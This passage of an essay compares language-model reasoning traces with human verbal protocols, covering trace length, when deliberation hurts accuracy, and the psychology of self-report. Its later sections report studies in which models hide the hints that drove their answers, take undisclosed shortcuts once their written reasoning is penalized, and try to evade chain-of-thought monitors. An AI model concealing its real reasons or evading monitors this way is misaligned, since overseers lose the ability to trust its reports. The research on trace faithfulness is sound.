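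He suggests that people stop when a choice is good enough, which Simon called satisficing, while models may overthink. But the percentages aren't directly comparable, because people spend part of their response time reading and clicking. If reading and clicking take five seconds of a ten-second response, a 31% longer response means 62% more thinking.

The match between people and models was weak for single decisions and strong for averages:

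| Decisions grouped by | Groups | Correlation, six models | Highest possible, given the noise in people's times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not grouped | | 0.15–0.19 | |
| Slurs, topics and users' identities | 4,284 | 0.35–0.41 | 0.43 |
| Slurs and topics | 420 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.88 |
| Slurs | 28 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.99 |

Only one person judged each pair, and that person may have been a slow reader or looked away from the screen. Davidson calculated that even a predictor based on the separate effects of everything he varied in the posts would correlate with single response times at only about 0.26. Averaging removes much of this noise, but it does not by itself create the match between human thinking time and model reasoning length. When he grouped pairs at random, the correlations stayed at about the level for single decisions.

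On average, models write more on the kinds of decision that people find hard, but this doesn't show that a long trace on a particular pair means a particular person would hesitate over it. Davidson proposes using trace length to pick out cases for human review, which makes sense for whole categories of post. For single cases, the evidence is how often a model chose the same post as the person. It did so in 51–63% of the pairs on which it wrote most, hardly better than chance, and in 75–95% of those on which it wrote least.

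### Does length measure work?

Critics of the PNAS study replied in the same journal in 2026. Dujmović used an analogy of a bird and a car to argue that two systems can behave alike but work differently. Newell, Shaw and Simon had faced the same objection in 1958. De Varda and colleagues answered that they claimed only a similar distribution of effort, not a similar mechanism.

Vankov and colleagues objected that the length of a model's reasoning might not reflect effort at all. They tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, which has a setting for low, medium or high reasoning effort. Changing the setting barely affected accuracy on five of six tasks, and the model wrote long traces even for problems like 2 + 2. They suspected that the model had learned to be wordy.

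In May 2026 Hu and Wang found that the setting made almost no difference to the match with people. They tested GPT-OSS-120B and a smaller version of it on the six tasks other than ARC. The correlation across tasks was 0.89 at every setting, and the average correlation within tasks barely changed.

Hu and Wang had noted that an unchanged match would be uninformative if the effort setting did not change the length of the traces, which it hardly did. For arithmetic, the lengths were practically the same at low and high effort, and for other tasks they changed little compared with the differences between tasks. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting limits how much a model may write, while its training determines how much it actually writes on each problem. That is plausible, but the experiment could not show what happens to the match when a model writes much more or less. By contrast, the time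 limit in Prystawski and Goodman's experiment cut people's typical response time from 3.5 seconds to 2.5.

Hu and Wang's arithmetic results are more useful. They compared easier problems with harder ones: addition with subtraction, sums without a carry with sums that have one, two numbers with three, and one-digit numbers with two-digit numbers. The models wrote more on the harder problems in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying slowed people down when the problem was in digits, but not reliably when it was in words, and the larger model showed the same difference. A general habit of wordiness would not produce this pattern. Hu had been one of the critics in PNAS and had suggested that traces might be a performance rather than a measure of thinking.

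Models sometimes write more on easier problems. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a study in which R1 wrote about 300 more tokens to square a number than to add numbers and then square the result. Despite the article's title, most of the ten models in the study wrote more on harder versions of the same task. The researchers also tested the models on pairs of math problems joined into one. A solver that works through the steps in sequence should write about as much for the joint problem as for the two separate problems combined, but all ten models' lengths were far off. The article reports no comparison with people, who might not pass this test either.

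A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), concludes that reasoning models write disproportionately long chains on simple problems, sometimes hundreds of times longer than an ordinary model's answer for little gain. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 often keeps checking after it has reached the right answer. Reasoning length can still correlate highly with human thinking time, because a correlation compares only relative amounts. If three problems take people 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and a model writes 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens on them, the correlation is perfect even if 10, 20 and 40 tokens would have been enough.

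For most problems, nobody knows how many steps were necessary. Mazes are an exception, because the A* search algorithm takes an exact number of steps to solve each one. Palod, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained small models from scratch on written A* searches. On trivial mazes with no obstacles, the models often wrote very long traces and sometimes found no solution. On mazes unlike those in training, trace length was only loosely related to the number of A* steps. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), by largely the same group, reports a correlation of only 0.02 for one such set of mazes.

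These small models had only imitated searches, while reasoning models also learn from rewards for correct answers. Hu and Wang cite an earlier study by Hu and others in which models trained to imitate a reasoning model's traces still wrote what looked like long reasoning, but the average correlation between its length and human times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to make length follow difficulty more closely, at least on familiar kinds of problem. The maze results give reason to doubt that this holds for unfamiliar kinds. Length also doesn't measure work that leaves no text, as when GPT-6 Astra solves a puzzle without writing any reasoning.

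### When thinking lowers accuracy

According to the survey, accuracy often rises with reasoning length and then falls. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that models' errors on questions about what other people know or believe clustered among the longest responses, especially on the hardest of three tests. Hard questions could cause both the length and the errors, though. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, compared the same models with and without extended thinking. Extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker meant but hurt on some trick questions about wording and physics, where a model's immediate answer was sometimes right.

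Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tried to predict when chain of thought makes language models perform worse. They adapted six tasks from psychology that people do worse on when they deliberate or put their thoughts into words, and compared the models' immediate answers with their answers after a chain of thought.

| Task | Effect of thinking on people | Effect of a chain of thought on models |
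|---|---|---|
| Recognizing "words" from an artificial grammar | Worse when prompted to put the patterns into words | Worse in most models |
| Recognizing a face | Worse after describing it | Worse in all six models tested |
| Learning labels for items when the obvious rule has exceptions | Slower, with more errors | Slower, by up to 331% more rounds of practice |
| Noticing that statements contradict each other | Worse after explaining how they could all be true | Mostly better |
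| Judging how a tilted glass of water will behave | Worse than imagining the movement | About the same |
| Choosing between options with many features | Worse choices | Better |

An artificial grammar is a set of hidden rules for stringing letters together. Suppose every word starts with T, continues with any number of P's and ends with X. Then TX and TPPX are words, but TPSX is not. Liu and colleagues showed models 15 words from a much more complicated grammar and asked whether a new string belonged, a task where guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 87.5% right when it answered immediately and 64.4% after a chain of thought. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview got 57.7% on a subset of the problems, compared with 94% for GPT-4o answering immediately, though these are two different models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy did not drop with a chain of thought.

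Liu and colleagues explain the first three tasks in the table by the limits of language, which people and models share. Words describe faces poorly, and explanations favor a broad rule over its exceptions. On the other three, people fail for reasons that don't apply to models. Most people have no training in formal logic, while models are trained on a great deal of it. People compare many features badly because they can't keep them all in mind, but a model's prompt keeps every feature available. With the glass, people do well by imagining the movement. The models probably can't do this in either condition, so writing out their reasoning wouldn't make them worse.

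The simple rule that thinking hurts models on the tasks where it hurts people held for only three of the six tasks. The rule works better if it accounts for why thinking hurts people, though Liu and colleagues did not test the possible reasons separately. They also tried Tree of Thoughts on the artificial grammars, where it did somewhat better than a single chain of thought but much worse than answering immediately.

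## Whether reported steps show how an answer was reached, 1977 to 2026

Newell worked out S3's rules from what S3 said, and researchers now draw conclusions about language models from what the models write. Both methods work only if the words match the process that produced the answer. Psychologists were debating whether people's reports meet this condition long before anyone could test it on a machine.

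### People explaining their own choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, made the best-known case against trusting people's reports of how they reached an answer. In one experiment, presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

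In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and then did tasks such as naming a detergent. On average, memorizing the pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students still remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

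About a third agreed, when asked directly, that the pairs had probably influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that even these students had noticed any influence. If 10 students in 100 say "Tide" without having seen the pair and 20 in 100 say it after seeing the pair, the pair influenced about 10 of the 100 who saw it. For some words no student reported an influence, while for another the number who reported one was 2.4 times the number the pair could have influenced.

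Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behavior by asking themselves what would normally cause it, and are right when the true cause happens to be a plausible one. In a supporting study, 152 students read a disturbing scene from a John Updike novel, some of them with certain passages removed. Removing the passages did not change the scene's emotional impact. But most readers of a passage about a messy crib said that it had increased the impact, just as students who had not seen the passage predicted it would.

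Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several limits of these experiments. They had looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research was selective and that their participants may have been responding to what the experimenters seemed to expect. The questions were also about causes. No single shopper could have observed the effect of position, which becomes visible only in a comparison of many people's choices. A person who can't say why they preferred the stockings on the right may still be able to list the numbers they tried in the Game of 24.

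### Thinking aloud and explaining afterward

Simon and the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), proposing that people can report what they are attending to, which is whatever their short-term memory holds at that moment. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head briefly holds 315, the product of 45 and 7, and can mention it. Someone adding 3 and 4 remembers that the answer is 7, so there are no steps to report.

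They distinguished three levels of verbalization by how much work a person does to turn thoughts into words:

| Level | What the person puts into words | Example | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thoughts that are already in words | Saying the digits during mental arithmetic | None |
| 2 | Thoughts in another form, which the person has to translate | Describing the shapes and colors on a slide | Slower, perhaps with gaps, but the same course of thought |
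| 3 | Selected thoughts, or explanations of them | Giving a reason for every move | May change the thinking itself |

The evidence they collected mostly fits these predictions. Newell and Simon had compared seven people who thought aloud while working on two theorem-proving problems in logic with 64 people at Yale who worked on them silently. The two groups explored much the same parts of the problem space and succeeded about equally often. In a study where people had to find the rule for choosing between letters on slides, those who thought aloud took about 50% longer but solved as many problems. But people who had to give a reason for each move in the Tower of Hanoi did much better on a later six-disk version than people who did not.

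Ericsson and Simon also predicted when reports would be incomplete or wrong. People can't report steps that never reach short-term memory, such as recognizing a face. Practice makes more steps automatic, so experts can report less than beginners. Under a heavy mental load, people tend to stop talking. After the task, they have to retrieve their thoughts from long-term memory and may fill the gaps by guessing. They can also answer yes to "Did you use X as a subgoal?" without remembering anything, but if they mention X unprompted, they probably did use it.

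Most of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed broke these conditions, because they asked people to explain, to compare themselves with others or to imagine a different situation. The problem-solving experiment in their review, by Norman Maier in 1931, is a closer test. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When people were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Within about 45 seconds, most of them tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some had earlier seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

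Ericsson and Simon noticed, as others had not, that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step reported the hint, while those who left it out said the solution had come all at once. They concluded that the hint had led directly to the answer and dropped out of memory before anyone could report it. This explains the omissions well, but it is a weaker explanation of why people credited the useless hint, which looks more like the guessing that Nisbett and Wilson described.

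Ericsson and Simon's account is also difficult to refute, because they can explain any false report by saying that the person never attended to the relevant information. They admitted that the disputed studies contained little evidence of what people had attended to. Still, the two sides disagreed less than it seemed. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, what they plan to do and often the intermediate results of their thinking. Most of what S3 said was of this kind, and so was most of what the engineering student said in 1961 while he chose rules of logic.

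### Whether talking changes the thinking

Ericsson and Simon's theory implies that a researcher can predict which tasks people can do while thinking aloud without changing how they think. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) tested this in *The validity of verbal protocols* with 24 students and four tasks. They expected thinking aloud to interfere with adding three three-digit numbers mentally, which loads short-term memory, and with a visual pattern test, because people have to translate the patterns into words. They expected no interference with anagrams or choices between gambles. In the gambles, the students had to pick the one worth more on average, for example a 32% chance of $6.90 (worth $2.21) or a 54% chance of $4.30 (worth $2.32).

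| Task | Expected to be safe? | Effect of thinking aloud on accuracy | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles | Yes | 20 points higher | 22% longer |
| Anagrams | Yes | No reliable change | 44% longer |
| Addition | No | 14 points lower | 7% longer (not reliable) |
| Visual patterns | No | No reliable change | 7% longer (not reliable) |

The theory correctly predicted the results for addition and anagrams, but not for gambles and visual patterns. Russo and colleagues suggested that students who had to speak may have done the multiplication for the gambles properly instead of taking shortcuts. Only six students did each task under each condition, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

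They also had students solve problems silently and report their thoughts immediately afterward. With only their answer in front of them, the students reported 25% to 74% fewer thoughts than students who had talked while working, depending on the task. With the original addition problem in front of them, they reported about a third more, and probably reconstructed some steps they did not remember. This supports Ericsson and Simon's warning about reports given afterward, even when the delay is only a few seconds.

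The analysis of 94 studies that Wurgaft and colleagues cited is *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011). It found that thinking aloud did not change accuracy on average, while describing or explaining one's thoughts improved it. But an average of zero can hide effects in opposite directions. Russo and colleagues found no overall difference across their four tasks because the gain on gambles and the loss on addition largely canceled out. Peebles (2013) found that thinking aloud made people worse at interpreting line graphs. Russo and colleagues' advice to include a silent group in every such study is sensible even for researchers who accept the theory.

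### The same conditions in a language model

Reasoning traces meet some of Ericsson and Simon's conditions better than speech does. The model writes the trace before its answer, so there is no delay in which to forget, and the researcher has every word. An explanation that a user requests after the answer is much weaker evidence of how the model reached it. The model generates that explanation as new text, which need not match the calculations behind the answer, so it may be no more reliable than the shoppers' reasons for choosing their stockings.

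Writing also plays a different part in a language model's reasoning than speech does in a person's. Ericsson and Simon wanted people to think the same way whether they talked or not. Hearing a partial result may help a person remember it, but most of the thinking goes on without speech. A language model's text feeds into everything it writes later, and the text's content matters, as Wei and colleagues' test with a row of dots showed. A researcher can't ask whether writing disturbs a silent version of the same process, because the writing is part of the process. But a step can affect the answer without having the same meaning for the model as for a reader.

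The condition about attention is the hardest to apply to language models. People can usually report the intermediate results of slow, deliberate thinking because these results pass through short-term memory, which holds very little. Nobody has shown that a language model has a similar bottleneck between its internal calculations and its text. The text does not show the steps a model works out while producing a single token, much as people cannot report the steps of an automatic skill, and GPT-6 Astra can solve whole puzzles within a single token.

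Ericsson and Simon said that experimenters should ask people for their thoughts, not their reasons. Training influences a model's reports much as an experimenter's instructions influence a person's, but it applies to everything the model writes. Developers can reward traces that people find readable, as DeepSeek partly did with R1, or penalize traces that mention something undesirable. Either could change the wording without changing the calculations behind the answer.

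### Influences that the trace leaves out

Researchers call a trace *faithful* to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tested the faithfulness of language models' explanations much as Nisbett and Wilson had tested people's, by adding an influence and checking whether the explanation mentioned it. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions from 13 kinds of reasoning task. Sometimes the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was (A), and sometimes the user suggested a wrong answer. These influences lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Of 426 explanations that supported the answer the prompt favored, only one mentioned the influence.

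In one case, the model had to judge whether the sentence "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was plausible. Without the pattern of (A) answers, it wrote that Rooney is a soccer player and that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer. With the pattern, and "implausible" as option (A), it wrote that the phrase was not common in soccer and probably came from another sport. The explanation left out the real influence and gave a false reason, as Nisbett and Wilson's subjects did.

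Those were ordinary models, and reasoning models might have done better. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored one option, or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When the hint changed a model's answer to the suggested one, they checked whether the model mentioned the hint in its trace. Claude did so 25% of the time and R1 39%. Traces that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a long trace doesn't necessarily disclose what influenced the answer.

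They then used reinforcement learning in six settings that rewarded following a hint even when the hinted answer was wrong. The model learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in at least five of the six settings it mentioned the hint in less than 2% of its traces, although nobody had trained it to hide anything.

These tests show that a trace can omit a decisive influence, but the low percentages don't apply to every task. A model can copy a hinted answer without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. For a long calculation, it may need to write down the intermediate results. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that this need makes traces more useful for spotting complicated misbehavior. In their tests, models that needed written reasoning for a harmful task struggled to evade a monitor without substantial help.

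Training can weaken this advantage. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the written reasoning would have thought the model was behaving much better. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

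### Testing whether the answer depends on the trace

Another test is to change the trace and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on the changed part. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut traces short or inserted errors into them, then had the model answer. They tested eight open models in many languages and found that the models relied on their traces more in other languages than in English, and that larger models relied on them less. This fits the comparison with human skill, since a more capable solver needs fewer explicit steps.

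The test can mislead in both directions. A model may have finished the problem before the point where the researchers cut the trace, and the rest may have been checking, which Marjanović and colleagues found R1 often does. A model that ignores an inserted error may have noticed it. Zhao and colleagues' other experiment avoids this difficulty by giving a model identical traces with the question in different languages. The model's accuracy still changed, so something other than the trace was affecting its answers.

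### Correct answers with invalid steps

A trace can also fail in a simpler way, by containing steps that do not lead to the answer. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, measured how often this happens in artificial school math problems that a program can check step by step. One of them runs roughly as follows:

- Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is a part of the intestine).
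- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.
- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- How many organs does a salt marsh have?

The numbers restart from 0 after 22, like hours on a clock, so they stay small. A marsh has 18 + 3 = 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. Each manatee has 21 + 18 = 39 organs in total, which becomes 16. The marsh has 21 × 16 = 336 organs, which becomes 14.

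Puduppully and colleagues trained small models from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations, using only correct and economical solutions as examples, and then tested them on longer problems. At 15 operations, 0.5% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. At 23 operations, 31.6% did (750 of 2,376). A reader could find no error in just over half of those invalid traces without comparing them with the problem. The error was almost always a step that used the wrong quantity.

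Some of these failures are less serious than they sound. In the manatee problem, a model that adds the number of manatees, instead of the number of salivary glands, to the number of ilea still gets the right sum, because both numbers are 21. Luck also plays a part, since a program that always answered 0 would score about 15%. But among the problems on which the model did not produce both a valid trace and a correct answer, it still got about 30% right, so guessing 0 can't explain all of these correct answers.

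In further experiments, they deliberately damaged the training examples. One model learned from solutions in which the first tenth of the sentences had their tokens scrambled. Its own traces also began with scrambled text, so none of them was valid, yet it did as well as the normal model. When three tenths of the sentences were scrambled, the model still solved 75% of the problems with 15 operations, compared with 25% for a model trained to answer without a trace. A trace can therefore help a model even when part of it is unreadable.

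Another model was trained on problems paired with solutions to different problems. It solved 82% of the problems within the training range, while writing steps about quantities that weren't in them. A model trained without any steps solved 88%, so the mismatched steps didn't help. The model trained on mismatched solutions must have found its answers, mostly to short problems, without using the steps it wrote.

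That separates words from process as completely as anything Nisbett and Wilson reported, but Puduppully and colleagues produced the separation deliberately, in models thousands of times smaller than DeepSeek-V3. They state that they measured whether the steps were valid, not whether they were faithful. A wrong step can still be faithful, because it can accurately record wrong thinking. S3's claim that any two numbers add up to an even number was false, but Newell learned something from it about how S3 had concluded that R was odd.

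### Reading traces as protocols

The case for treating a trace like a protocol rests mainly on the trace's effect on the answer. Traces can also contain information that a list of actions would not. Puduppully and colleagues mention an August 2026 investigation of a large group of interacting AI agents by the research group METR. From the raw traces, METR reported that agents had recruited others into risky experiments, and that one had considered sacrificing its own success for the good of the group. A rule that Karl Duncker, the psychologist who devised the tumor problem, applied to protocols also suits this evidence. He thought a protocol fairly reliable "only for what it positively contains", so an omission proves nothing.

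The omitted hints are consistent with Duncker's rule, but the Wayne Rooney example isn't, because its trace gave a reason that had not produced the answer. In a 2026 position paper, Subbarao Kambhampati, who worked on the study of invalid traces, and colleagues argued that researchers should stop describing these texts as reasoning or thinking. They have a point about explanations that merely sound right, since training on human writing makes a model good at producing them. But traces can still be useful as evidence. The models trained on valid solutions solved long problems far better than the model without traces, so the steps helped produce the answers.

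Zhang, Jin and Xue (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction*, take a position between these two and draw on Ericsson's and Simon's work for it. They treat a trace as a claim to check against outside evidence. Their subject is the table, called a Q-matrix, that test designers use to record which skills each question requires. They had four language models solve fraction problems and label every step with one of four skills. For 4 4/12 − 2 7/12, the steps are:

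1. Borrow one whole to get 3 16/12 (borrowing).
2. Subtract the whole numbers, 3 − 2 = 1 (separating whole numbers).
3. Subtract the fractions, 16/12 − 7/12 = 9/12 (basic subtraction).
4. Reduce 9/12 to 3/4, which gives 1 3/4 (simplifying).

Zhang and colleagues built tables from the labels and compared them with a table made by experts and with the answers of 536 people who had taken the test. The tables built from the labels overlapped with the experts' table by 0.81 on average, less than the 0.88 for tables the models wrote directly, and they varied more from run to run. Writing out the steps did not make the result more accurate, but it let the researchers find the step behind each disagreement and judge whether the model had made a mistake or solved the problem in another legitimate way. Asking for a skill label on every step is a Level 3 request in Ericsson and Simon's terms, so it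 may have changed how the models solved the problems.

This kind of checking works well for fractions, because experts can say what each step requires. They have no such standard for most of what people want to know about an AI system, such as what it is trying to achieve. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) proposes a more direct source of evidence called thought logging, a running record of what a system takes to be true, how probable it considers various things and what its goals are. He thinks that knowing which concepts are active inside a network is not enough, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system whose goal is not to kill anyone. Newell's graph of S3's states, which he inferred from S3's words, was a log of this kind for one person and one puzzle. Chalmers expects a full version for AI systems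 to take a long time, but he thinks partial progress should be possible.
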